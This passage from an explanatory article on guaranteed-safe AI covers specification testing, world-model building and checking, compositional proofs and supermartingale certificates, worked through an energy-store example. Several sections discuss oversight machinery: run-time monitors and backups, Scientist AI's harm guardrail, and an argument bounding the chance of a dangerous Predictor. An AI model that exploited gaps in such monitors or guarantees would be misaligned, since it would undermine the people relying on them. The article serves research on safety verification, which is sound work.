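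The simulated developer was a language model that had been given the correct specification. A human expert would be vaguer and less consistent, which suggests that real interviews would help less. On the other hand, a Verina task already comes with a usable description. An operator's single sentence leaves out far more, so there is more to learn by asking questions.

### Testing the specification

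Analysts can test a draft specification before anyone tries to prove that a system meets it. The simplest test is to have the operator label a number of runs as acceptable or not, then check that the draft classifies them the same way. This catches a draft that forbids normal operation, for instance by treating planned maintenance as a failure. It misses errors that the examples don't cover, and the worst runs are often ones the operator has never seen.

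Testers use mutation testing to find draft specifications that are too permissive. They alter correct behaviour and check whether the specification rejects the altered version. In an example Lahiri reports, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that lists the elements two arrays have in common. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but automated testing showed that it accepted an empty list whatever the arrays contained, because it did not require the shared elements to be present.

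For the store, a tester might alter the controller so that the charge reaches zero ten days into the second year. The one-year specification would accept the altered controller, and the operator would have to say whether the later failure matters. Mutation misses errors that nobody thinks to introduce. Lahiri adds that the alterations should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems make, since a specification that rejects absurd outputs may still accept plausible wrong ones.

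A specification can also hold vacuously, meaning for a trivial reason. Suppose a rule specifies what the controller must do when the backup generator fails, but the generator never fails in the world model. Every controller then obeys the rule. A vacuity check finds such cases by testing whether the triggering condition can ever occur, or by making the requirement stricter and seeing whether the verdict changes. Changing the numbers in the dressing robot's collision formula would have shown that the 0.9 had no effect. Testers should also try trivial controllers, since one that does nothing satisfies the controller's-fault reading. But a requirement passes a vacuity check if it has any effect, even if it protects the store for a week when the operator meant a year.

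A consistency check tests whether any system could satisfy all the requirements together. Chakraborty and colleagues ran FRET's consistency check on their formulas and found a conflict. One requirement made the robot confirm a command immediately if the command was ambiguous or risky. Two others required it to use several channels of communication, such as speech and gesture, before confirming. The researchers proposed a correction but don't report whether the corrected set passed. The check also showed that the requirements left the robot's initial state underspecified, and it timed out on some groups of formulas.

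FRET's consistency check can't yet handle probabilities, so it drops them. "With probability at least 0.9999 the store never runs empty" becomes "the store never runs empty", which no controller can guarantee if a long enough calm is possible, so the tool would report a conflict where there is none. Dropping an upper limit reverses the intent of a requirement. "With probability below 0.0001 the store eventually runs empty" becomes a requirement that the store run empty. This is a serious gap for GS AI, because most of its specifications contain a probability. Requirements can also be consistent with one another even if all of them ignore the inverter.

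### The audit

An auditor who knows the hardware might catch the inverter problem by reading the specification and asking what "empty" means. Ammann expects such work to matter more as AI systems take over proof search, because trust will then depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. But even careful readers often miss errors, so auditors need software that shows them surprising cases. Besides the specification that reviewers had rated too highly, the automated tests that Lahiri describes found three wrongly labelled specifications and two inconsistent ones in the same collection that human labelling had missed.

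ARIA's interface projects are meant to help experts turn their safety requirements into formal specifications. When Dalrymple sought teams for these projects in February 2025, his list of uses included eliciting specifications, updating them after a counterexample, and reviewing sample runs alongside a proven guarantee. Ammann adds that the software should reveal hidden assumptions. One team, HASH, is a company that also works on pharmaceutical supply chains. In an interview with ARIA (2026), HASH described its task as designing the interfaces people need to understand and trust the programme's systems.

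Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that promotes AI-assisted formal verification, has planned work at an earlier stage: collecting use cases, sketching interfaces, and writing requirements documents and product roadmaps for others to use. It hopes that early adopters will find formal methods cheap and easy. This groundwork is useful but provides no evidence yet that experts write better specifications with such tools.

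ARIA's own measure of success won't provide that evidence either. Under the call for proposals, other teams in the programme will rate the interfaces for relevance, usefulness and performance. Users can like an interface and still approve a wrong specification with it. A more informative test would be to plant known errors in a set of specifications, such as a limit per hour where the operator meant per year, and count how many the experts find with and without the interface. TiCoder's developers ran roughly this kind of comparison with 15 people, so the test need not be large.

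## How can world models be built and checked against reality?

An expert may find every planted error in a specification and still receive a worthless guarantee, because the proof covers only the world model's version of the store, and the real store beside the substation can behave differently. Someone has to describe how the real store behaves and then find out where that description is wrong.

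Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model, and level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can interpret. At level 2, a machine-learning system generates causal models, and developers test whether it gives enough weight to models people have already proposed, such as those in the scientific literature. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A system can mix levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

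### Models that experts write

The expert starts from the quantities in the specification, here the charge, and lists everything that can change them within an hour. She writes a rule for each change, sets its numbers from measurements, and records the conditions under which it holds. Where she is unsure, she allows extra possibilities. For example, she might model the store's charge as rising or falling by one unit each hour, with the chance of a rise between 0.55 and 0.65, and record that these rules hold above freezing.

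Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists have done so for epidemics and particle collisions. The examples that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, which date from 2011 to 2022, are evidence that experts can write these models where the surroundings are known or controllable. They don't show how often the finished models are wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Level 3 better describes an epidemic simulator, for example, because nobody has derived one from physics.

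World models written by experts typically fail by omission. If the expert never thinks of frost, no rule mentions it, and a colleague who checks the rules one by one finds nothing wrong. However, the expert knows her own assumptions better than someone who receives a machine-built model knows the assumptions in it.

### Programs that a language model drafts

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw random values and condition on observed ones. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) explains that these two additions separate the description of a model from the calculation of its consequences. A program for the store might draw the day's weather, draw a gain or a loss for each hour with a probability that depends on the weather, and condition on last year's readings. General-purpose software then works out which values of the unknowns fit those readings. An engineer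 can read the program and object to its assumptions, for example that drawing the weather once a day ignores wind that often changes at noon.

In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple wanted language models to do much of the drafting. They would extract physical parameters from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, propose ways to combine them into probabilistic models, and suggest corrections where the data were inconsistent. Teams of people would still audit the result.

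Developers can score a draft world model against real data before an expert sees it. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes Pinductor, which does this in small grid worlds. A language model drafts code for how the world's hidden state begins, changes and produces observations. Pinductor then runs many simulations of the draft using the actions an agent took. It compares the simulated observations with what the agent saw, including the visible squares, the agent's direction and any object it carried. A draft scores better when its simulated observations are closer to the recorded ones.

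Hypotheses that improve a world model's predictions of some events can worsen its predictions of others, as *WorldLLM* (2025) found in a text-based game. A language model wrote the hypotheses in plain language instead of as programs. A prediction counted as correct if the true next state was among the three that the world model ranked highest. Without any hypotheses, the world model was correct on every transition in which the player came to hold one object, but on none in which the player came to hold two or made a plant grow. With hypotheses from one variant of the method, accuracy rose to 34 per cent for two objects and 40 per cent for plants, though with a spread larger than these averages. Accuracy for one object fell from 100 to 71 per cent.

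Errors in a drafted program typically look plausible. Treating hours as independent is the textbook way to model gains and losses, so a language model may well do it and a tired reviewer may well accept it. The choice of test can also hide such an error. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to write a new probabilistic program for each situation it read about, then compared the programs' answers with people's judgments, with hand-crafted models and with the language model's own direct answers. Agreement with people is the right test for a theory of human reasoning but the wrong one for a model of a battery, because people may share the program's mistake.

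### Distributions over many explanations

Both methods described so far usually produce a single model. A Bayesian learner instead keeps many and weights each by its prior plausibility and how well it explains the data. Calculating these weights exactly is usually infeasible, but Dalrymple and colleagues describe two approximations. Developers can train a neural network to sample theories in proportion to their probability given the data, or they can keep a population of candidate programs and reweight them as data arrive. Both approximations get closer to the exact answer with more computation.

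Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI belongs to this family. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a version in which one component generates explanatory theories and another answers questions by combining them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design, in which a Predictor is trained to assign probabilities to statements in ordinary language.

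The data first go through a step called contextualisation, which is meant to make the system explain what people write rather than imitate it. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of executed programs enter as facts. A sentence such as "the wind dropped at noon" is rewritten as "the duty engineer wrote at 12:10 that the wind dropped at noon". Whether the wind dropped is then a hidden variable, which the Predictor has to estimate as a possible explanation of the engineer's note.

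The Predictor can answer a question directly or through an Explainer, which proposes hidden statements such as "today is windy". The Predictor gives a probability for each hidden statement and for the answer if that statement is true, then takes a weighted average. Suppose windy and calm days are equally likely, and the store gains in 90 per cent of hours on windy days and 30 per cent of hours on calm days. The average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the direct answer should also be 0.6. Training penalises inconsistencies among these probabilities. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

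Bengio and colleagues also argue that the Predictor would have no aims of its own, because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and C is the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that R is tiny because a complicated harm would require many coordinated false reassurances, and that C is small because nothing in training favours such a pattern. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the case for safety depends on how small they are. The paper supports its claims about their size with plausibility arguments.

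Even if the argument succeeds, it covers only part of what a world model must do. The bound is relative to the probabilities that the available data support, not to the truth. The paper leaves open whether those data are enough to recognise a hazard, and it does not address errors caused by too little data. Contextualisation is so far a list of requirements with no finished algorithm, although every later step depends on it.

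*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven ordinary language models on 1,590 shared prompts for the kind of consistency that Scientist AI needs. Each item gave a model some records, such as a fault-inspection log, and asked in separate calls for the probability of an event, of each hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. Potash measured the gap between the direct answer and the average calculated from the other answers. The gap was measured in log-odds, a scale on which a direct answer of 0.65 in the wind example would be off by about 0.21. The mean gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than two percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. The gaps almost vanished on synthetic items that stated every number. They were widest where models had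 to interpret words like "usually" and follow a chain of linked claims.

A large gap was a useful warning, since answers with gaps above 0.5 had errors 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as answers with gaps of 0.1 or less. But a small gap is only weak evidence that an answer is accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's average error against the true probability was 0.34, about four times its inconsistency. When a learner of this kind fails, its answers are typically consistent with each other but wrong, which its own consistency checks can't detect.

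Learned theories can also be hard to audit. The system in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) explains each change it observes with a short program. It also learns what the program's basic steps do, so an engineer could see the order of the steps without knowing what they mean.

### How many hours of data?

Whoever writes the model of the store has to get the chance of an hourly gain from somewhere. Suppose the operator wants to know it to within 0.05, and accepts at most a 1 in 100,000 chance that the estimate misses by more. Hoeffding's inequality says how much data is enough. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the share of gains in n independent hours, then

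P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

With t = 0.05, the right-hand side must be at most 0.00001. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2 / 0.00001) / (2 × 0.05²) = 12.206 / 0.005 ≈ 2,441.2,

so 2,442 hours suffice, or about 102 days. If the store gained in 1,465 of them, the operator can use the interval from 0.55 to 0.65, and a later proof has to cover every value in it. The 1 in 100,000 takes up a tenth of the operator's total risk limit of 1 in 10,000, which leaves 9 in 100,000 for the proof.

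Extra precision takes far more hours here than extra confidence. Making the chance of error a hundred times smaller adds 921 hours, while narrowing the margin from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the total to about 61,000 hours, or seven years.

This calculation assumes that the hours are independent, but wind comes in spells. In the extreme case, all 24 hours of a day have the same outcome. The 2,442 hours then contain only about 102 independent observations, and the margin at the same confidence grows from 0.05 to about 0.24. The interval becomes 0.36 to 0.84, which includes 0.5. No starting charge is safe at 0.5, so the operator can't prove anything useful. Getting the margin back to 0.05 would take 2,442 days of data, or nearly seven years.

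Dependence between hours causes a further error that more data can't fix. Even if the 0.6 chance of a gain is exactly right, a model that treats hours as independent gives 24 losses in a row a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. In the store with day-long spells, this happens on four days out of ten. The modeller has to change the rule that treats hours as independent. The inequality also concerns only the average chance of a gain during the recorded hours, so 102 summer days provide little evidence about January.

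### Testing a finished model

The usual first test is prediction on held-out data. The modeller sets aside, say, the last month of readings before building the model, then compares them with its predictions. The comparison must use a quantity that matters to the specification. A model that treats hours as independent would match the data on the share of gains, which is about 60 per cent in both, but would fail on the longest run of losses.

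Held-out data can also show when to distrust a model. *MLE-World* (2026) used a language model to predict the output of machine-learning programs without running them. It sorted held-out programs into five groups by the model's confidence, and the more confident groups had more correct predictions in every field of the output. An operator could use such a score to decide which predictions to check. But a good ranking doesn't establish that predictions made with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 per cent of the time, and applying a probability limit of 1 in 10,000 requires accurate probabilities.

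Data also contain only what happened to occur, so testers look for runs to which the model gives zero probability. For the store, they would search old logs for an hour in which the charge moved by two units, or one in which a full store should have gained charge but could not. One such hour refutes the model, but a single gain or loss cannot refute a probability of 0.6.

They can also choose new experiments. The method in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) samples candidate programs from a language model, weights them, and picks the next query on which their predictions disagree most. If the candidates agree about mild days but disagree about a frosty night, the operator should test the store on a frosty night. But if every candidate ignores frost, it never causes their predictions to disagree, so the method never selects it for testing. Somebody who knows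 batteries still has to propose conditions that no candidate covers.

Pinductor shows a related trade-off. Its draft models are usually deterministic, so rejecting every draft with a single mismatch would eliminate nearly all of them. It therefore softens each draft to give every real observation some positive probability. This is sensible for ranking rough drafts, but a softened model doesn't exclude any outcome, so developers would need to restore hard limits before anyone relied on it for a proof.

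Established science supplies constraints that need no new data. Conservation of energy limits how far a battery's charge can rise in an hour, and a learner that gives almost no weight to the standard account of how batteries age has probably gone wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that physics alone isn't enough, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law. For fields such as climate and epidemiology, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. This goal is realistic but weaker, since consistent models can all be wrong.

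### Watching the assumptions at run time

Some of a model's assumptions are easy to monitor while the system runs. For example, if the proof assumes that the charge never changes by more than one unit in an hour, a single reading can reveal a violation.

A false assumption about a probability takes longer to detect. Suppose a proof assumes that the chance of a gain each hour is at least 0.55. A monitor could sound an alarm when the store loses charge in 96 or more of the 168 hours in a week. If the hours are independent, this would cause a false alarm in about one week in 1,000 at worst. But if the chance of a gain drops to 0.45, the alarm has less than a one-in-three chance of sounding that week, while the store loses about 17 units on average. A store that began the week with 15 units may well be empty before the alarm sounds. A more sensitive alarm would sound sooner but would also interrupt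 normal operation more often. Modellers should therefore, where they have a choice, base a proof on assumptions whose failure is easy to detect.

When an alarm sounds, the trusted backup must still be able to rescue the system. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis describes a design in which a verifier checks, before each action, that the backup could still recover the system afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the previous check has already established that it can recover the system from that point. For the store, the backup might disconnect non-essential customers while enough charge remains for the hospital. However, the verifier uses the same world model as the original proof, so leaving frost out of the model would make both unreliable.

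### Is the world too complex?

Chaotic dynamics alone don't show that the world is too complex to model. Nobody can forecast the wind on a given day next winter, but decades of records can support limits on how often calm weeks occur. Modelling is harder when people don't know the rules that govern a system. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that the biology some of these proposals need is roughly a thousand years of progress away, and that about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

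The first of Dalrymple and colleagues' three replies to the objection is to include the model's own error in the guarantee, using the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound holds if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, whatever happened before. The probability of no error is then at least 1 − ε after one step, (1 − ε)² after two, and (1 − ε)ⁿ after n. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, and not the chance given what happened earlier, the guaranteed probability is slightly lower, at 1 − nε.

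For a year of the store's operation, n is 8,760 hours. To keep model error alone within 1 in 10,000, ε can be at most about 1 in 88 million per hour. Showing this from experience, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 263 million hours without an error, or 30,000 years for one store. A company with 500 independent stores would still need 60 years. So in practice, the value of ε has to be justified by an argument about why the model is right.

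The second reply, that a reliably dangerous AI system would show accurate models to be possible, has a further weakness. Such a system's model might not be accurate enough for verification, because a planner needs accuracy only along the path it chooses. It can prefer predictable routes, correct its course as it goes, and drop a plan that looks doubtful. A verifier, by contrast, has to cover every path the system might take, including those it enters by bad luck.

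The third reply is right that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions, but some assumptions are much smaller than others. An operator who installs a diesel generator has to assume that one machine will start, but needs to know much less about the wind. Proponents can likewise redesign the surroundings until a simple model is enough. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point with chess, whose rules are far simpler than any strategy for playing it well.

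The replies are most convincing where people made the rules or can limit what happens, as with software, machines and a store with a generator. They are also somewhat convincing where long records exist and the limit on risk is not too strict. They are much weaker for biology. Blocking a fixed list of DNA sequences needs little modelling, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that would judge whether any sequence, even a new one, stays below a set risk of harm. That system's world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and Hatfield-Dodds says this knowledge is missing.

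## Can verified models be assembled from reusable parts?

Suppose a company has recorded one battery's energy gains and losses for months, tested the battery on frosty nights, and paid an outside engineer to audit the model. Unless the model can be reused, the company has to pay for the same work at each of its 499 other batteries. With a reusable battery model, it checks the model once and then models only what differs between sites, such as the wind and the customers.

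Reuse also spreads mistakes. If the battery model leaves out frost, all 500 guarantees are wrong. But somebody only has to find the mistake once, provided the company knows which guarantees rely on the part.

### What a part must carry

The battery's equations don't tell another team when it may use them. The team also needs:

- an interface, which lists the quantities the battery exchanges with its surroundings and their units
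- assumptions about the neighbours, for example that customers never draw more than two units an hour
- a range of validity, for example 0 to 35 °C and batteries up to eight years old
- evidence, meaning the readings, tests and proofs behind each claim, and who audited them
- a version history, so that a site using version 3 learns that version 4 corrected the frost rule

Published scientific models can leave much of their structure for the reader to work out. In *Why build a categorical model?*, Hosgood (2026) rebuilt a published model of immune protection against respiratory viruses, which consisted of six equations, a table of parameters and an informal diagram. Infected cells die, release virus and produce interferon (a protein that interferes with infection). Hosgood had to decide whether to treat these as one process, two or three, because the equations are the same in each case. The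 choice matters to anyone who wants to add a drug that stops only the release of virus. He also lists his own mistakes, including arrows between the wrong boxes and a misspelling, "inteferon", that created a second substance. One of his diagrams also swaps the rates of virus and interferon production.

### Promises that depend on the neighbours

Few guarantees about a part hold unconditionally, because its behaviour depends on its neighbours. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated in the 1980s, each part's guarantee holds only as long as its neighbours meet theirs. For example, the store might be guaranteed to keep the voltage within 5 per cent of normal if the hospital draws at most 2 units an hour. The hospital might be guaranteed to draw at most 1.5 units an hour if the voltage stays within 10 per cent of normal. To join them, an engineer only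 has to check that 5 per cent is within the hospital's 10 per cent limit and that 1.5 units is within the store's 2-unit limit, without examining the inside of either model.

This looks circular, since each promise relies on the other. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, give conditions under which it works. Let a part have current state s, input i, next state u(s, i) and visible output v(s). Let φ mark its safe states, α the inputs it accepts and γ the outputs it promises. The part keeps its promise if

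φ(s) and α(i) together imply φ(u(s, i)), and

φ(s) implies γ(v(s)).

A safe state with an acceptable input leads to another safe state, and a safe state always produces a promised output. When engineers join several parts, they must also show that the promised outputs, together with any assumption about the outside world, ensure that every part receives an acceptable input.

If the store and the hospital both start in safe states, their outputs meet their guarantees. Each therefore receives an acceptable input, so both are safe an hour later, and the same argument applies to each following hour. The argument isn't circular, because safety in the next hour depends only on guarantees met in the current one. It doesn't cover a restart after a blackout, when neither part begins in a safe state.

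### Stable parts, unstable whole

Such yes-or-no promises don't record how strongly one part disturbs another. Suppose a cable joins two stores, North and South, and each has a controller that steers its charge towards a target. Let x₁ be North's deviation from its target and x₂ South's, and let a plus sign mark the value an hour later. Leaving chance aside, the engineers have established that

|x₁⁺| ≤ 0.5|x₁| + 0.3|x₂|

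|x₂⁺| ≤ 0.4|x₁| + 0.5|x₂|.

On its own, each store at least halves its deviation every hour. The cable adds at most 0.3 of South's deviation to North's, and at most 0.4 of North's deviation to South's.

If South's deviation never exceeds M, North's settles at or below 0.6M, the solution to b = 0.5b + 0.3M, so North's gain is 0.6. The same calculation gives South a gain of 0.4 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. A disturbance that travels from one store to the other and back shrinks to at most 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of its size, so it dies out. In control engineering, a small-gain condition requires this product to be below 1.

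Adding the two inequalities gives a certificate that is easy to check:

|x₁⁺| + |x₂⁺| ≤ 0.9|x₁| + 0.8|x₂|.

The total deviation falls by at least a tenth every hour. This total is a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that falls as the system runs.

Now suppose a thicker cable raises the couplings from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.5. Each store is as stable on its own as before, so teams that verified each one separately would find nothing wrong. But the gains are now 1.2 and 1, and their product is 1.2. If both stores start one unit above target and disturb each other as much as the limits allow, North is 1.1 units from its target after an hour, 1.15 after two and about 3.2 after a day. With a product above 1, the two promises are no longer enough to prove stability. The real stores may still be stable, because they may disturb each other less than the limits allow.

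The plain total of the deviations can fail as a certificate even when the pair is stable. If South's effect on North is 0.7 and North's effect on South is 0.2, the gain product is 1.4 × 0.4 = 0.56, so the pair is stable. But if South starts one unit off target and North starts on target, the total can rise to 1.2 within an hour. Counting South's deviation twice fixes this, because |x₁| + 2|x₂| falls by at least a tenth every hour. For two stores of this kind, weights that work exist exactly when the gain product is below 1. The right weights depend on what a part connects to, so a library should store each part's coefficients as well as any finished certificate.

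Adding more parts can also break a design that worked. Suppose each store halves its own deviation every hour but adds at most a tenth of it to every other store's deviation. Five such stores always recover. With six, these limits no longer guarantee recovery, and with seven, the deviations can grow.

### How far the theory reaches

Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funds, apply the same idea to systems that change continuously. Each part's Lyapunov function tends to fall, but each connection uses up some of that fall, and these amounts add up. The whole is stable only if there is "enough slack" left. In the first pair of stores, North's deviation falls by half each hour and the effect on South uses up 0.4, which leaves 0.1 of slack, while the thicker cable leaves none.

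Their worked example for Lyapunov functions has two parts in series, so no disturbance returns to its source. Their framework also allows loops like the cable, but they give no Lyapunov example of one, and they leave practical software to future work. Their result concerns stability, whereas a GS AI specification usually limits a probability. They hope to extend the method to supermartingale certificates, which can bound probabilities.

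A model assembled from random parts can underestimate the chance that they fail together. When Capucci and Myers place two random parts side by side without a connection, they treat the parts' random changes as independent. Suppose the North and South stores each have a 1 in 100 chance of running empty on a winter night. If these events are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000, but if the same calm empties both stores, it could be as high as 1 in 100. The modeller has to make the wind a separate part that feeds both stores. Otherwise, a valid proof could still give a figure up to a hundred times too low.

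Risk limits are also hard to reuse. If the operator allows a site a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, a battery certified only to that limit uses up the whole allowance. If the site has 100 parts and the engineers simply add up their risks, each part needs a limit of about 1 in a million. A certificate strict enough for one customer may therefore be too weak for the next.

### What the software can join

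The Topos Institute, which researches category theory (the mathematics of how structures fit together), develops CatColab, a web application that lets people build models together. Its developers explain in *CatColab* that they strictly separate a model from any simulation or other analysis of it. This makes models easier to reuse, because a team that receives only simulation code has to extract the equations before it can prove anything about them.

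Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) let users import one model into another. In one example, the developers start with a small diagram showing that prey feed predators and predators eat prey. They import it twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass, and join the copies at the rabbits. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) added imports for Petri nets (diagrams of processes that turn some things into others), which the developers used to add vaccination to a standard epidemic model. Since Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), imports have worked for every type of model in CatColab. Users can also search for existing models and go back through a dated history of edits.

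CatColab already provides an interface and a version history, but joining equations doesn't preserve what people have proved about them. In the basic epidemic model, the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people always add up to the same total. If vaccination then moves people into a fourth group, the total for the first three falls, even though nobody has changed the original part. In their accounts of these releases, the developers don't mention a way to attach such a property to a part or to reject a connection that breaks it.

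Physics models get even less checking. *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, July 2026) presents a way to join an equation for surface water to one for plant growth and simulate the result. A 2024 attempt at physics models ran into trouble partly because CatColab couldn't join models of this kind. It now can, but it stores the combined equations without checking that their types match, because the researchers are still working out the mathematics.

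The simulation runs in Decapodes.jl, which belongs to AlgebraicJulia, a collection of open-source modelling packages. Topos Institute's *Collaborative modelling* describes how another package, StockFlow.jl, came out of work on epidemics with the University of Saskatchewan and UC Riverside. According to *ACT for modeling*, a post on a category-theory forum, developers are building ideas from the theory that Myers works on into CatColab. That could eventually combine certificates with reusable models.

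Engineers have shared model parts for much longer. Modelica, a language for describing machines by their equations, has a standard library of electrical, mechanical and thermal components. When an engineer joins two electrical connections, the software sets their voltages equal and makes the currents sum to zero. A component can also stop a simulation if a condition such as temperature leaves the range in which the component is valid, but this check covers only the runs that somebody simulates.

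### Why theorems are easier to share

Mathlib, the main mathematical library for the proof assistant Lean, is already a large collection of verified parts. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counts 285,000 theorems, 135,000 definitions and 770 contributors. The entries depend heavily on one another. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), which counts entries differently, maps 308,129 entries and 8.4 million links between them, or about 27 links per entry.

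Mathlib needs constant maintenance. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1,500 open contributions and some 30 maintainers, most of whom also have other duties. Lean checks the proofs, so reviewers concentrate on whether the definitions are well designed and fit the rest of the library. When somebody renames a theorem, the old name keeps working for several months and triggers a warning. Moving about a million lines from Lean 3 to Lean 4 took ten months of coordinated work and left more than 5,000 notes about workarounds, about 1,500 of which remained two years later. A model library would need similar care, and Ammann lists as an open question how ARIA's open-source tools will be maintained and governed after the programme ends.

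People can safely use a Mathlib theorem they didn't write, because Lean won't accept its conclusion until they have proved its hypotheses. Anyone can also recheck the whole library, and one checker in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* did so in 63 seconds. A library of battery models would not offer the same safety, because the models' hypotheses concern temperature, age and customers, which somebody has to measure. Unlike proofs, these measurements go out of date as the battery ages.

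Generality is another difference. Mathlib's contributors prefer general definitions and weak hypotheses, so that one theorem serves many users. A battery model for every site might have to allow any chance of an hourly gain between 0.45 and 0.7, a range too wide to prove any starting charge safe. A better library part would give the risk of running empty as a function of the chance of a gain and the starting charge. One proof of that formula could serve every site, and each operator would measure the local chance of a gain. This would save most of the proof work but much less of the data collection.

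AI systems could write many reusable parts. They already produce Tau Ceti, a library that builds on Mathlib, and Rothgang recommends it to anyone who just wants a large open collection. He values Mathlib for its community and for definitions and statements that experts have audited. Auditing parts for battery models would also require data.

### Has a verified part moved between projects?

Verified parts can be reused in mathematics and software. Baanen and colleagues report that industry researchers used Mathlib to verify SampCert, a framework for differential privacy, which protects individuals in published statistics. The closest precedent in engineering is the seL4 microkernel. The HACMS teams could reuse its 2009 proof because it concerns code, which is the same in every copy, but the proof didn't give them a verified model of a helicopter.

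CatColab's predator-prey and epidemic examples show models being reused, but its own developers built them as demonstrations, and the parts have no safety proofs. The evidence would be much stronger if a second team reused a verified battery model, kept its proof, and needed less work than starting again.

Ammann says one obstacle is that a team using a proof it didn't produce needs good reason to believe the proof applies to its own system. A battery from a new supplier, for example, might have the same label but different chemistry. Suppliers may also want to keep their models secret, so she suggests adapting cryptographic methods that let outsiders check a certificate without seeing sensitive details. A buyer could then confirm that the proof was valid but might be unable to tell that the hidden model left out frost.

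## How can a limit on the probability of harm be proved?

For the energy store, the certificate can be a short formula V(x), where x is the charge. Its value is high when the store is nearly empty and low when it has plenty in reserve. If V meets three conditions, its value at the starting charge is an upper limit on the probability that the store ever runs empty:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
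3. In every safe state, the average value of V one step later is no higher than its value now.

Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, so V is a supermartingale certificate. Control engineers often call such a certificate a "stochastic barrier function".

### Why the limit holds

A gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair or losing games, and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding £100. If the chance were higher, she could stop on reaching £100 and finish with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in games that never favour her. The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939.

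The proof for V is the same argument. Follow a run from its starting state x₀, and freeze the value of V as soon as the run reaches an unsafe state. Before the freeze, the value doesn't rise on average, by condition 3, and afterwards it doesn't change. So after n steps its average is still at most V(x₀). Runs that have reached an unsafe state by then each contribute at least 1 to that average, by condition 2, and all other runs contribute at least 0, by condition 1. Therefore

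P(unsafe within n steps) ≤ average frozen value after n steps ≤ V(x₀).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on n. As n grows, the left-hand side rises towards the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so V(x₀) is an upper bound on that probability too.

The proof fails without Condition 1, which is easy to overlook. A gambler with unlimited credit can double her stake after every loss and is then almost certain to come out ahead, although each game is fair. Her average gain is still zero because, in the rare cases where she loses, her debts are enormous.

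### The energy store in full

The store gains one unit an hour with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4. A natural first guess is V(x) = rˣ for some r between 0 and 1, since this is positive everywhere and equals 1 when the store is empty. An hour later, its average value is

0.6rˣ⁺¹ + 0.4rˣ⁻¹ = rˣ(0.6r + 0.4/r).

Condition 3 therefore requires 0.6r + 0.4/r to be at most 1, which is true for every r from 2/3 to 1. The smallest value gives the lowest limit on the risk. With r = 2/3, the bracket is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, so V stays exactly level on average, and

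P(the store ever runs empty) ≤ (2/3)^x₀.

For this to be at most 0.0001, x₀ must be at least ln 10,000 / ln 1.5 ≈ 22.7. So 23 starting units are enough, with a risk of about 0.000089.

Other values of r give valid certificates that are less useful. With r = 0.8, the bracket is 0.98 and the proof is sound, but the operator would need 42 units. Failing to prove with this V that 30 units are enough would not show that they are too few. With r = 2/3 the limit happens to be exact, because charge tends to build up over time, so V shrinks towards zero on every run that doesn't end with an empty store.

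Now suppose the operator knows only that the chance of a gain lies between 0.55 and 0.65, the interval that 2,442 hours of records supported. The certificate has to satisfy condition 3 for every value p in that range. Take V(x) = (9/11)ˣ, where 9/11 is 0.45/0.55. An hour later the average is V(x) times

(9/11)p + (11/9)(1 − p).

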